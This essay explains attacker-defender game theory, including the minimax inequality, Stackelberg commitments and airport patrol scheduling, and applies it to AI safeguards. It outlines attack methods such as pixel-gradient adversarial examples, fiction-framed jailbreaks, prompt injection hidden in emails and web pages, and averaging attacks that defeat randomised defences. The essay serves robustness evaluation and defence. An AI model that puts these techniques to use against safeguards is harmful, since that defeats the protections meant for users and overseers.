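# Move order in attacker-defender games and the robustness claims it supports

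## Attackers, defenders and the order of moves

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which one side protects something and the other tries to get past the protection. Security researchers have long thought in these terms about spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion, and more recently about image classifiers and language models.

The order of moves matters because the player who moves second can respond to what the other has done. A spam filter may stop every message written before its release, then miss many written afterwards, once spammers have learned what it lets through. Safeguards around AI systems face the same problem, so a developer whose safeguard stopped every attack tried in testing cannot claim on that basis that it will stop every attack.

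### Three kinds of attack

Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda so that Google's classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. They shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, a change that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, describes as unnoticeable.

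The attacker works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel in that direction by the same small amount ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the picture has n numbers and the weights have average size m, the total can shift by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. The method uses the gradients of a particular model, which measure how its error responds to each pixel, so the attacker needs that model, or a similar one, before starting.

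Attackers target language models with text, through jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. For example, a user whose request for dangerous instructions was refused might ask again, saying it is research for a novel. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Somebody else hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's intent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, based on whether the attacker is working against the model's designer or its user.

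Criminals already use prompt injection. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). A few months earlier, another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

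### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

A developer who claims that a defence works has to specify which attackers it works against. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attacker has. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For example, a spammer might want to get as many messages as possible past a filter, know which words the filter scores but not their scores, and be able to rewrite messages but not tamper with the filter's training data. Biggio and colleagues then assume that the attacker acts rationally, which lets the designer work out the best attack given that goal, knowledge and capability.

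The usual labels for the attacker's knowledge are coarse. In the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send it queries, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on image classifiers and divided the attacker's knowledge more finely, into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence. They also found that attackers who cannot see the model can mount attacks almost as strong if they have information about its training, so keeping a model's parameters secret gives less protection than one might hope.

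Cryptographers settled their version of this question long ago. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a cipher system. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, explains that all the security must lie in the choice of keys, and that the designer should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

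Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to AI, assuming an attacker who knows how the defence works and has a great deal of computing power. The fit is imperfect because a trained model has no obvious counterpart to a cipher's key, a small secret that its owner can easily replace. Modern cryptography also often has formal proofs of security. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that developers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work in practice.

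One can also object that the principle assumes the attacker knows too much. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) quotes an earlier warning that assuming an all-knowing attacker may make the analysis overly pessimistic. The paper's own example is a social media site that bans people the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture, so an attacker may get very few chances to probe the filter. The objection seems right for that site, provided that banned users cannot open new accounts. But it is a weak reason to assume ignorance in general, because a developer can rarely check what attackers have found out, and a defence that depends on their ignorance can fail without warning.

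### Leaders, followers and the minimax inequality

Game theorists call any situation a game if somebody in it can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. The people or organisations involved are the players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a plan for what to do in response to every strategy the others might use. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player.

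The leader commits first, and the follower chooses after seeing that commitment. A best response is a player's best choice against a given choice by the other player. A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, such as a coin toss between two filters. In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player can gain only by harming the other, according to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania.

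Real attacks are only roughly zero-sum. A spammer wants money, not the filter's failure for its own sake, and the filter's owner also wants ordinary mail to arrive. In games with such mixed interests, a player can sometimes benefit from committing first. Committing first never helps in a zero-sum game, so any disadvantage of doing so is easiest to see there.

Write S for the attacker's success: 1 if the attack gets through and 0 if the defence blocks it. When the attacker leads, the defender answers each attack with the defence that makes S smallest, and the attacker picks the attack for which this smallest value is largest. When the defender leads, the attacker answers each defence with the attack that makes S largest, and the defender picks the defence for which this largest value is smallest. The minimax inequality connects the two outcomes:

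**max over attacks of (min over defences of S) ≤ min over defences of (max over attacks of S)**

The attacker does at least as well when the defender has to go first. *Minimax theorems*, a set of University of Michigan course notes, gives a short proof. An attack succeeds no more against the defence best suited to stop it than against any other defence. So the most an attacker can achieve by going first is no more than the best attack can achieve against any given defence, including the one a defender going first would choose. The proof assumes nothing about the attacks or the defences, so it applies to both image classifiers and chatbots.

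When S is always 0 or 1, the two sides of the inequality differ in the order of "for every attack" and "there is a defence". An attacker who moves first is certain to fail if *for every attack there is a defence* that blocks it, but a defender who moves first is safe only if *there is one defence* that blocks *every attack*. Similarly, every lock in a building can have a key without there being a master key. A developer who patches each jailbreak as it turns up gathers evidence that every jailbreak has a patch, but not that any single version of the system withstands all of them.

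A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a developer can run one of two filters on a chatbot. The fiction filter catches harmful requests dressed up as stories but misses requests in cipher, and the cipher filter does the reverse. The attacker's success is then:

| | Fiction attack | Cipher attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiction filter** | 0 | 1 |
| **Cipher filter** | 1 | 0 |

If the developer commits to a filter first and the attacker finds out which, the attacker uses the attack that this filter misses and always succeeds, so S is 1. If the attacker commits to an attack first and the developer finds out which, the developer runs the filter that blocks it, so S is 0. The filters and attacks are equally good in both cases.

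Suppose that both sides randomise and neither sees the other's choice. The developer runs the fiction filter with probability p, and the attacker uses the fiction attack with probability q. The attack gets through when the filter and the attack do not match, which has probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This equals one half if either p or q is one half, whatever the other is, so each side can guarantee itself a result of 0.5 and nothing better. John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value of this kind. In mixed strategies, the "inequality becomes an equality", as lecture notes from the University of Washington put it, and going first is no disadvantage.

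That result depends on the attacker not seeing how the coin landed. An attacker who knows the whole procedure, including that p is one half, still succeeds only half the time, but one who learns the outcome of the toss is again certain to succeed. The outcome is roughly like Kerckhoffs's key, a small secret inside an otherwise public system. But a defence that fails half the time is weak where the harm is serious, and an attacker who can try both attacks while the same filter is running will get through by the second attempt.

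Running both filters might block too many ordinary users. If it would not, the pair is a single defence that stops both attacks, so S is 0 even when the developer goes first, and the attacker gains nothing by waiting. Moving last is therefore an advantage only when no such defence is available. With two attacks, anyone can use the table to check whether one is, but a language model accepts too many possible texts for anyone to check by listing the attacks.

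Developers have to rely on tests instead, and the choice of attacks determines which side of the inequality a test concerns. A static evaluation uses attacks fixed before the defence was built or without regard to it, so in effect the attacker has gone first. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing language-model defences on old collections of known jailbreaks and prompt injections, because it leaves out attackers who adapt. Even an adaptive test can miss the best response, in which case the measured success rate is lower than a better attacker would achieve.

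Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence looks more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, and they treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. The early results of Goodfellow and colleagues contain a small example. They trained a network that reads handwritten digits partly on adversarial examples. Its error rate was 17.9% on new adversarial examples computed against it with their one-step method, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same kind without this training. But adversarial examples computed against the original network fooled the newly trained one 19.6% of the time. An attacker who can see the new network can also reuse those examples, so a best response would have succeeded at least 19.6% of the time.

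### "Who goes first and is the game repeated?"

Gilmer and colleagues raised this question in 2018. They objected that papers on defending image classifiers invoked security without describing a game that any real attacker would play. They wanted researchers to specify the attacker's goals and knowledge, the inputs the attacker can produce, and the order of play.

Gilmer and colleagues think the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker goes first. Any procedure for making attacks that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with some fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train a new model to handle them, or a detector to spot them. If the procedure depends on the parameters of the defender's model, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Several detectors of adversarial examples seemed effective until attackers took the detectors into account,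 and Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this cycle of claims and refutations.

When attackers and defenders play repeatedly, a defence can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack. Spammers and the makers of spam filters play against each other continually, as do malware authors and antivirus companies. Companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them. These detectors can still catch known malware from unsophisticated authors or help route suspicious files to the right human expert.

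The attacker may also ignore the rules the defender assumed. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers and found that nearly all of them let the attacker make only a small change, by some mathematical measure, to a randomly chosen picture. They could not find a real system whose attackers had to work under the strictest version of this limit, in which nobody can tell the altered picture from the original. For example, somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a guarantee against small pixel changes does not cover this. An attacker who chooses after the defence is in place can look for such gaps.

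Gilmer and colleagues draw on Biggio, Fumera and Roli to specify who must anticipate whom. In the reactive arms race that Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker studies the classifier and finds a way round it, the designer analyses the new attacks and retrains the classifier or adds features that detect them, and the cycle repeats. In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates likely attacks and prepares countermeasures before release. Gilmer and colleagues turn these two ways of working into rules of the game, under which a reactive defender may change the defence after seeing attacks and a proactive defender must anticipate them. The change matters because two designers can do the same simulations before release even if only one of them can update the classifier afterwards.

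Training a model on simulated attacks is a natural proactive defence. Goodfellow and colleagues did this and noticed that each training step adjusted the network against the current attack without accounting for how the attacker would respond to the adjustment. When they tried other kinds of attack that let training account for the response, the benefit was smaller, perhaps because those attacks were easier to resist.

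Biggio and colleagues expect anticipation to slow each round of the arms race rather than end it, since the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find a weakness. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) mentions in a footnote that, in certain abstract models, defenders who learn from attacks as they arrive can compete with defenders who plan ahead. Gilmer and colleagues found that many papers on detection did not make clear whether the defence they offered was proactive or reactive, and that critics who showed a detector to be useless as a proactive defence had not discussed whether it might work as a reactive one.

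### Information and the chance to revise

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order of moves depends mainly on "whether and when players know about other players' actions", and very little on clock time. Its example is two competing businesses that plan marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but if neither knows what the other has decided, game theorists treat the choices as simultaneous. Chess is sequential because each player sees the other's move before answering it.

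In the earlier example of the chatbot with two filters, suppose the developer picks a filter in January and the attacker writes an attack in March. If the attacker doesn't know which filter is running and gets only one attempt, the game is the same as if both had chosen at the same moment. If the attacker can send test messages first, each reply reveals something about the filter, and the attacker can base the real attack on the developer's choice.

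For security purposes, moving last means choosing after the other side's choice is fixed and can be learned about, but before the other side can change it. For example, the attacker who planted the hidden text that Zscaler found on websites acted before any agent read the page, but this gave defenders no advantage until they knew about the text. After its discovery, an agent's developer could block the page or train the agent to ignore such text, and the defender would then be moving last with respect to that particular text. The attacker can then rewrite the page. If the rewriting takes an afternoon and the developer's next update takes a month, the attacker has the last move for nearly all of that month.

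## When committing first helps a defender

Game theorists who plan police patrols advise the defender to commit first and let the attacker learn the plan. This advice seems to contradict the minimax inequality, but they can prove that a defender who follows it well never does worse than by choosing at the same time as the attacker, and sometimes does better. Researchers who break machine-learning defences, by contrast, find that the attacker gains by waiting until the defence is in place.

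Both groups are right, but they mean different kinds of commitment. The patrol planner commits to probabilities, such as guarding one terminal on two days out of three. The attacker may learn those probabilities but doesn't know where the guard will be tomorrow. The developer of an image classifier usually commits to one fixed model, which the attacker can study. The patrol planner also compares going first with choosing simultaneously, while the minimax inequality compares going first with going last.

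### How a commitment can raise the leader's payoff

The leader-follower model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, and its standard example is two firms deciding how much to produce. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a firm that can commit to a quantity before its rival may do much better than if both decided at once. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best-respond to it. The usual prediction for simultaneous play is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

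*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows the difference with a small game. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays a, which gives the leader one more than b in either column. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 1. The pair (a, c) is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

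If the leader commits to b, the follower does better with d, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better with a mixed commitment. Suppose the leader plays a with probability x. The follower then expects x from playing c and 1 − x from playing d, so d is a best response when x is at most one half. The leader's payoff is 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, which reaches 2.5 when x is one half. The follower is then indifferent, and game theorists conventionally assume that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The leader loses little without this assumption, since playing a with probability 0.49 gives the follower a strict reason to choose d and still earns the leader 2.49.

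The leader gains by giving up the freedom to play *a* every time. Announcing the plan without being bound to it would achieve nothing, because the leader would always switch to *a* to collect the extra unit, and the follower would foresee that and play *c*. If the leader moved last instead, the other player would play *c*, knowing that the leader would respond to any move with *a*, and the leader's payoff would again be 1. Moving last is therefore not always an advantage when the players' interests partly overlap.

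For randomising to help the leader, the follower must also not see the result before responding. If the leader tosses a fair coin between a and b and the follower sees the result, the follower answers a with c and b with d. The leader then gets 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5, which is worse than the 2 from committing to b. Conitzer concludes more generally that randomising over fixed commitments that the follower will see can never beat the best fixed commitment.

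### Von Stengel and Zamir's result

The leader's gain in this game is an instance of a general result. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose the leader commits to their strategy from any Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so the follower either plays it or breaks a tie in a way that is at least as good for the leader. The leader therefore gets at least the Nash payoff, and may do better with a different commitment.

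Without the convention about ties, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere within a range. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that this range still compares favourably with the range of Nash payoffs. They proved the same for correlated equilibria, in which a trusted third party privately advises each player what to do. An earlier version of the paper, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), notes that the result fails with three or more players.

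Committing first can also hurt a player who commits to a single option. A player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors and tells the opponent will lose every round. Committing to play each option a third of the time neither helps nor hurts, because the game is zero-sum.

Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a computer can easily find the best commitment using linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. For each possible response by the follower, the computer finds the leader's best mix among those that make that response optimal for the follower, then keeps the best result. In the game above, c is optimal when x is at least one half, which gives the leader at most 1, and d is optimal when x is at most one half, which gives the leader up to 2.5. The task becomes much harder when the leader doesn't know the attacker's type,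 and no known method stays fast as the number of types grows.

### One guard and two targets

In a zero-sum game, a mixed commitment can still limit a defender's losses. Suppose one guard can protect either of two targets, worth 2 and 1, and the attacker chooses one to attack. The defender loses that target's value unless the guard is there.

If the guard's position is fixed, the defender should protect the larger target. An attacker who knows this hits the smaller one, so the loss is 1. If the guard instead stands at the larger target with probability p and at the smaller one otherwise, the expected loss is 2(1 − p) from an attack on the larger target and p from an attack on the smaller one. The attacker picks the target with the greater expected loss, so the defender does best by making the two equal, at p = 2/3. The expected loss is then 2/3 for either target.

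| The guard's plan | What the attacker learns | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the larger target | The plan | 1 |
| Fair coin toss between the two | The probabilities | 1 |
| At the larger target with probability 2/3 | The probabilities | 2/3 |
| At the larger target with probability 2/3 | Each day's roster | 4/3 |

If somebody leaks the roster each morning, the attacker always hits the unguarded target. The defender then loses 1 on two days out of three and 2 on the third, an average of 4/3. This is worse than always guarding the larger target, which requires no secrecy. The probabilities also matter, because even with a secret roster, a guard who picks a target by tossing a fair coin does no better than one who always stays at the larger target.

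The defender would also lose 2/3 if both sides chose at the same time, because the attacker can guarantee that much by hitting the larger target a third of the time. Publishing the probabilities therefore neither hurts nor helps the defender. A defender who could see the attack coming and move the guard in time would lose 0, so the mixed plan recovers only part of what a defender loses by having to go first.

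### When it matters whether the attacker is watching

Defenders often don't know whether attackers have studied their plans. An attacker may decide surveillance isn't worth it, or the guards may be in plain clothes. This uncertainty would be a serious problem in the small game with rows and columns, because the best commitment against a follower who sees it is a poor choice against one who can't. It isn't a problem in zero-sum games, because the best mixed commitment is also a Nash strategy.

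Real security problems are rarely zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore studied a broader class called security games, in which each side has two payoffs for each target, one if it is attacked while guarded and one if it is attacked while unguarded. Guarding an attacked target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but the amounts need not be equal. They proved that the defender's Nash strategies in such a game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best attainable payoff, as in a zero-sum game.

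The result for Stackelberg strategies needs one more condition. A schedule is a group of targets that one guard can cover together, and any part of a schedule must also be a schedule. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. The proof is by contradiction. If a Stackelberg plan left the attacker with more than the minimum, the defender could guard each of the attacker's favourite targets slightly more, while keeping them equally attractive and more attractive than the rest. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, and the defender would do better at every one of them, so the plan could not have been the best.

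The condition holds if each patrol covers a single terminal. It fails if a guard must cover targets in fixed pairs. Korzhyk and colleagues built a game in which one guard covers either the first and second targets or the third and fourth. The defender much prefers an attack on the first target to one on the second, and the attacker has no interest in the third or fourth. The Stackelberg plan still spends half the guard's time on the second pair, because more cover on the first pair would push the attacker towards the second target. This plan gives the defender a payoff of 9.5. If the attacker cannot see the plan, the time spent on the second pair is wasted. The only Nash plan always covers the first pair, the attacker hits the second target, and the defender gets −2.

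The result also fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, even if each guard covers only one. In another of their games, the defender has one guard and three targets, and the attacker hits two of them. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is attacked with one. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 without a guard and nothing with one. If the attacker is watching, the defender guards the first target two thirds of the time to steer both attacks to the other two, and the expected loss is 5. An attacker who cannot see the guard will hit the first target whether or not it is guarded. Since a guard there reduces the loss by only 1, the defender leaves that target open in the Nash equilibrium, and the expected loss is 12.5.

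Korzhyk and colleagues then generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg plan failed to be a Nash plan in fewer than 6% of games, even when the guards had to cover fixed groups. With two or three attacks, it failed in many more. A defender facing several attacks may therefore need to know whether the attacker is watching. The researchers also proposed a model in which the attacker has a fixed chance of seeing the probabilities. When the Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan, it remains an equilibrium choice whatever that chance is. Otherwise, the best plan may be neither the Stackelberg plan nor a Nash plan.

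### Learning a commitment by watching it

An attacker can rarely read the defender's probabilities directly and more often estimates them by watching for some days. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies the case where the follower, here the attacker, sees a limited number of draws and best-responds to the frequencies in that sample.

Outside zero-sum games, the ideal commitment is fragile because the leader has usually pushed the probabilities to the exact point where the follower is about to change response. In the earlier game, a leader who plays *a* with probability 1/2 relies on the follower to choose *d*. But after an odd number of observations, there is a 1/2 chance that the follower has seen more *a*'s than *b*'s, in which case it chooses *c*. The leader gets 0.5 when this happens and 2.5 otherwise, an average of 1.5, and longer observation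 doesn't raise that average. Muthukumar and Sahai give an example in which the leader's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 0 in the same way.

Their remedy is to commit to a mix further from the point where the follower would switch to c. Suppose the leader plays a only 30% of the time. The ideal payoff drops to 2.3, but a follower who has watched 25 draws will wrongly choose c less than 2% of the time, so the leader still expects about 2.26. Muthukumar and Sahai showed how to construct such commitments in general and proved that the leader's payoff approaches the ideal one as the follower sees more draws. They also proved that a leader can gain only a limited amount by leaving the follower unsure of the commitment.

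In zero-sum games, a leader who makes the ideal commitment has already assumed the worst response, so a follower's mistake cannot hurt the leader. The guard's two-thirds plan is an extreme case, since the loss is 2/3 whatever the attacker believes.

Muthukumar and Sahai also tested random security games with five targets and one attack, and their adjusted plans did much better on average than the ideal ones. This result is compatible with the theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues, even though the theorem seems to imply that observation doesn't matter in such games. The theorem shows only that the Stackelberg plan is a best response to an attacker who plays a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee the Stackelberg payoff against an attacker who has misread the plan and hits the target that the defender most wanted to protect.

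Watching also makes a commitment credible. The police choose a patrol every day and the attacker can wait, so the police can build a reputation for following certain probabilities. The attacker must be able to see past patrols but not the next one, so the police can't build a reputation for anything outsiders never see.

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) calculates how much a leader loses when the follower can't tell some of its actions apart, using a game where the leader has four actions. The leader gets 2 with simultaneous moves and 6.5 with full commitment, by splitting evenly between the first two actions. If the follower can't tell the first action from the second, or the third from the fourth, it won't believe a promise to play the second action half the time, because the first always gives the leader a higher payoff. The leader can still build a reputation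 for how often it plays each pair, which gets it at most 3.5.

### Los Angeles airport and the air marshals

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November they also used it to assign dog patrols to terminals. Milind Tambe, one of its designers, said in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the police were most worried about a vehicle bomb, and wanted to keep attackers from finding gaps through surveillance.

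*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how ARMOR works. The police are the leader, and the follower is an attacker of uncertain type, perhaps a well-financed terrorist or a smuggler. Each type has its own payoffs, which depend on the chance of getting caught and the damage an attack would do. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker may value the publicity even if caught. ARMOR computes the best mixed commitment and draws a schedule from it, which officers can override. With two checkpoints and three possible sites, for example, it might place them at the two most valuable sites 70% of the time and at each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. In the largest game for a single attacker type, the police had 784 possible assignments of dog teams and the attacker had eight terminals to choose from.

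In the model, three dog teams that ARMOR placed did better than six placed uniformly at random. This fits the patrol example, where a fair coin toss was no better than a fixed guard. But the comparison uses payoffs estimated with security experts and assumes that attackers best-respond to them, so it mainly shows what follows if the model is right.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) gathered the other evidence in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. Some of them had helped build ARMOR, but they openly acknowledge the gaps in the evidence. In laboratory experiments, paid volunteers played a game about pirates and treasure that imitated an attack on a terminal. Depending on the condition, they could see none, some or all of the defender's strategy. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition, often by a large margin. This is useful evidence that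 the method doesn't depend on perfectly rational attackers, though it comes from volunteers rather than terrorists.

The field evidence is thinner. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, which led to five arrests. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many stops the old schedule would have produced. The old schedule repeated a fixed sequence of sites, which an observer could learn. The police had also moved from one checkpoint a day to several because their budget had grown, so comparing arrests before and after ARMOR would not have isolated its effect. Taylor and colleagues considered switching the system on and off to measure the difference, but judged this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They also could not measure deterrence, which may be the main benefit, because that would require counting attacks that didn't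 happen.

The US Federal Air Marshals Service uses a similar program, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to commercial flights. Marshals return to their starting point, so each usually covers a pair of flights. In principle a marshal could cover only one of the pair by posing as an ordinary passenger on the other, but attackers would have to believe that the marshal would sit still during a hijacking. The condition on subsets therefore fails, and theory alone doesn't guarantee that the Stackelberg plan is also a good choice against an attacker who isn't watching. Korzhyk and colleagues were reassured by their random games, in which the two kinds of plan usually coincided when groups were small and numerous. They report no field results for IRIS.

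### Which assumptions carry over to AI systems

Some AI developers can also hide their random draws from attackers. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can randomly choose which safety check to apply to each request, and the user sees only the reply. The developer can't hide the draw from someone who has downloaded the model, because that person controls the computer it runs on, including any random numbers it uses.

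The assumption that payoffs are known holds only roughly for a developer. A developer can rank the harms it wants to prevent and, like the airport police, divide attackers into types, but its estimates of what each type wants will be uncertain. Quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks barely changed ARMOR's schedules, but Taylor and colleagues warn that such models can be very sensitive to errors in the payoffs.

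A developer may gain most from committing first when it wants to deter attackers, because deterrence depends on interests that partly overlap. Suppose a developer credibly commits to closing the account of anyone who seeks help with a weapon. An attacker who values the account may decide not to try, which suits both sides better than an attempt that ends in a ban. But if a developer promises to have staff review a random sample of conversations and the reviews leave no trace, outsiders can't tell whether they happen, and the developer can save money by skipping them. By Conitzer's reasoning, attackers have no reason to believe such a promise unless somebody independent can check it.

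The assumption of a single attempt fits chatbots poorly. An attacker who fails at an airport checkpoint probably goes to prison, while a user whose request a chatbot refuses can often rephrase it within seconds. Suppose the attacker in the patrol game can try the larger target and, if the guard is there, walk over to the smaller one without penalty before the guard moves. Under the two-thirds plan, this attacker gains 2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 4/3. A leaked roster would give the same average, because the failed attempt reveals where the guard is. The developer can deter retries by banning accounts, or make them less informative by changing the draw between attempts.

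Theorems about two players are also of little use for predicting what happens when large numbers of attackers share what they find. Everyone else can learn where the guard is from one person's failed attempts, and they still have that information after the person's account is banned.

The assumption that both sides can list the targets fits language models worst. An attacker at the airport had eight terminals to compare and could find the best response with simple arithmetic. The police could use the same list to work out how much cover each terminal needed. Nobody can list every possible attack on a language model. The attacker therefore has to search and may miss the best attack, but the developer also can't calculate a mixed plan with a guaranteed limit on its losses, because it can't assign cover to an attack it hasn't thought of.

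## Defences that randomise or adapt after the input arrives

A developer who can't list the attacks in advance could leave part of the defence undecided until an input arrives. The server might draw random numbers that change how the model treats the input, or adjust the model to that input before answering. Both seem to let the defender move last, because the attacker has already committed to an input.

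Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on image classifiers. Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker can usually change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range. A model's robust accuracy is the share of attacked photographs it still labels correctly.

### Choosing the classifier at random

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses an example on a number line to show how randomising can help. Half of the points are labelled "minus" and sit at 0. The rest are labelled "plus" and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender has a left classifier, which labels a point plus if it lies below −1/2, and a right classifier, which labels a point plus if it lies above 1/2.

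An attacker who knows that the left classifier is running can make it mislabel every point. It already mislabels the points at 1, so the attacker only has to move the minus points to −1 and the plus points at −1 to 0. The right classifier fails in the same way.

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between the two classifiers after each point arrives. The attacker can still move every plus point to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But it has to move each minus point to one side or the other, where only one classifier is wrong, so the expected error falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker always moved the minus points to the right, a defender who learned this could run the left classifier and cut the error to 1/2. An attacker who also tosses a coin keeps the error at 3/4, and then neither side can gain by changing its plan.

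The example allows the defender only these two classifiers. A third that labelled everything minus would be wrong half the time whatever the attacker did, which is better than the mixture. Randomising therefore helps only if no available fixed classifier does as well. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a simple game with linear classifiers and proved that its only pure equilibrium is robust, so the defender in that game does not need to randomise.

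Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many strategies, but a neural network has a continuum of possible settings and a picture has a continuum of possible changes. Meunier and colleagues proved that the order of moves still doesn't matter if both sides can randomise. With R for the expected error:

**min over mixtures of classifiers of (max over attacks of R) = max over attacks of (min over mixtures of classifiers of R)**

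The defender may not be able to reach the minimum exactly, but it can get as close as it likes. The theorem shows that the duality gap, the difference between the two sides, is zero. The proof needs an error measure that stays between zero and some fixed bound. It also needs a continuity condition: if pictures that cause a given error converge on a final picture, that picture must cause at least as large an error. Counting mistakes between two classes meets both conditions if the network's output varies continuously and ties count as mistakes.

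For security, it matters more that the theorem covers the error on a single attempt, averaged over a random draw that the attacker can't see. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that this error is small. In the number-line example, both sides of the equation equal 3/4.

The practical gain has been modest. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of networks that scored a little over one percentage point higher than a single network trained on attacks. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and they kept the better of two runs for each setting. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this training method isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium. They designed another method and proved that an idealised, continuous version of it finds the equilibrium.

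### Attacking the average

A defence may shift each picture by a random amount before classifying it, so an attack tuned to one shift may fail on the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked such defences with expectation over transformation. The attacker copies the defence and generates, say, thirty random shifts. For each shift, the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, then averages the results and changes the picture to increase the error. The attacker repeats this with new shifts until the picture fools the model on most of them.

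The method works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If x is the picture, t is a random transformation and f is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, then:

**∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]**

The attacker needs to know how the defence generates its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this approach as attacking all possible transformations at once.

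An attack of this kind can succeed only if one picture fools many of the draws. On the number line, no position for a minus point fools both classifiers. Real networks differ less from each other, and an adversarial example made for one often fools another. This may be why the mixtures on CIFAR-10 gained so little.

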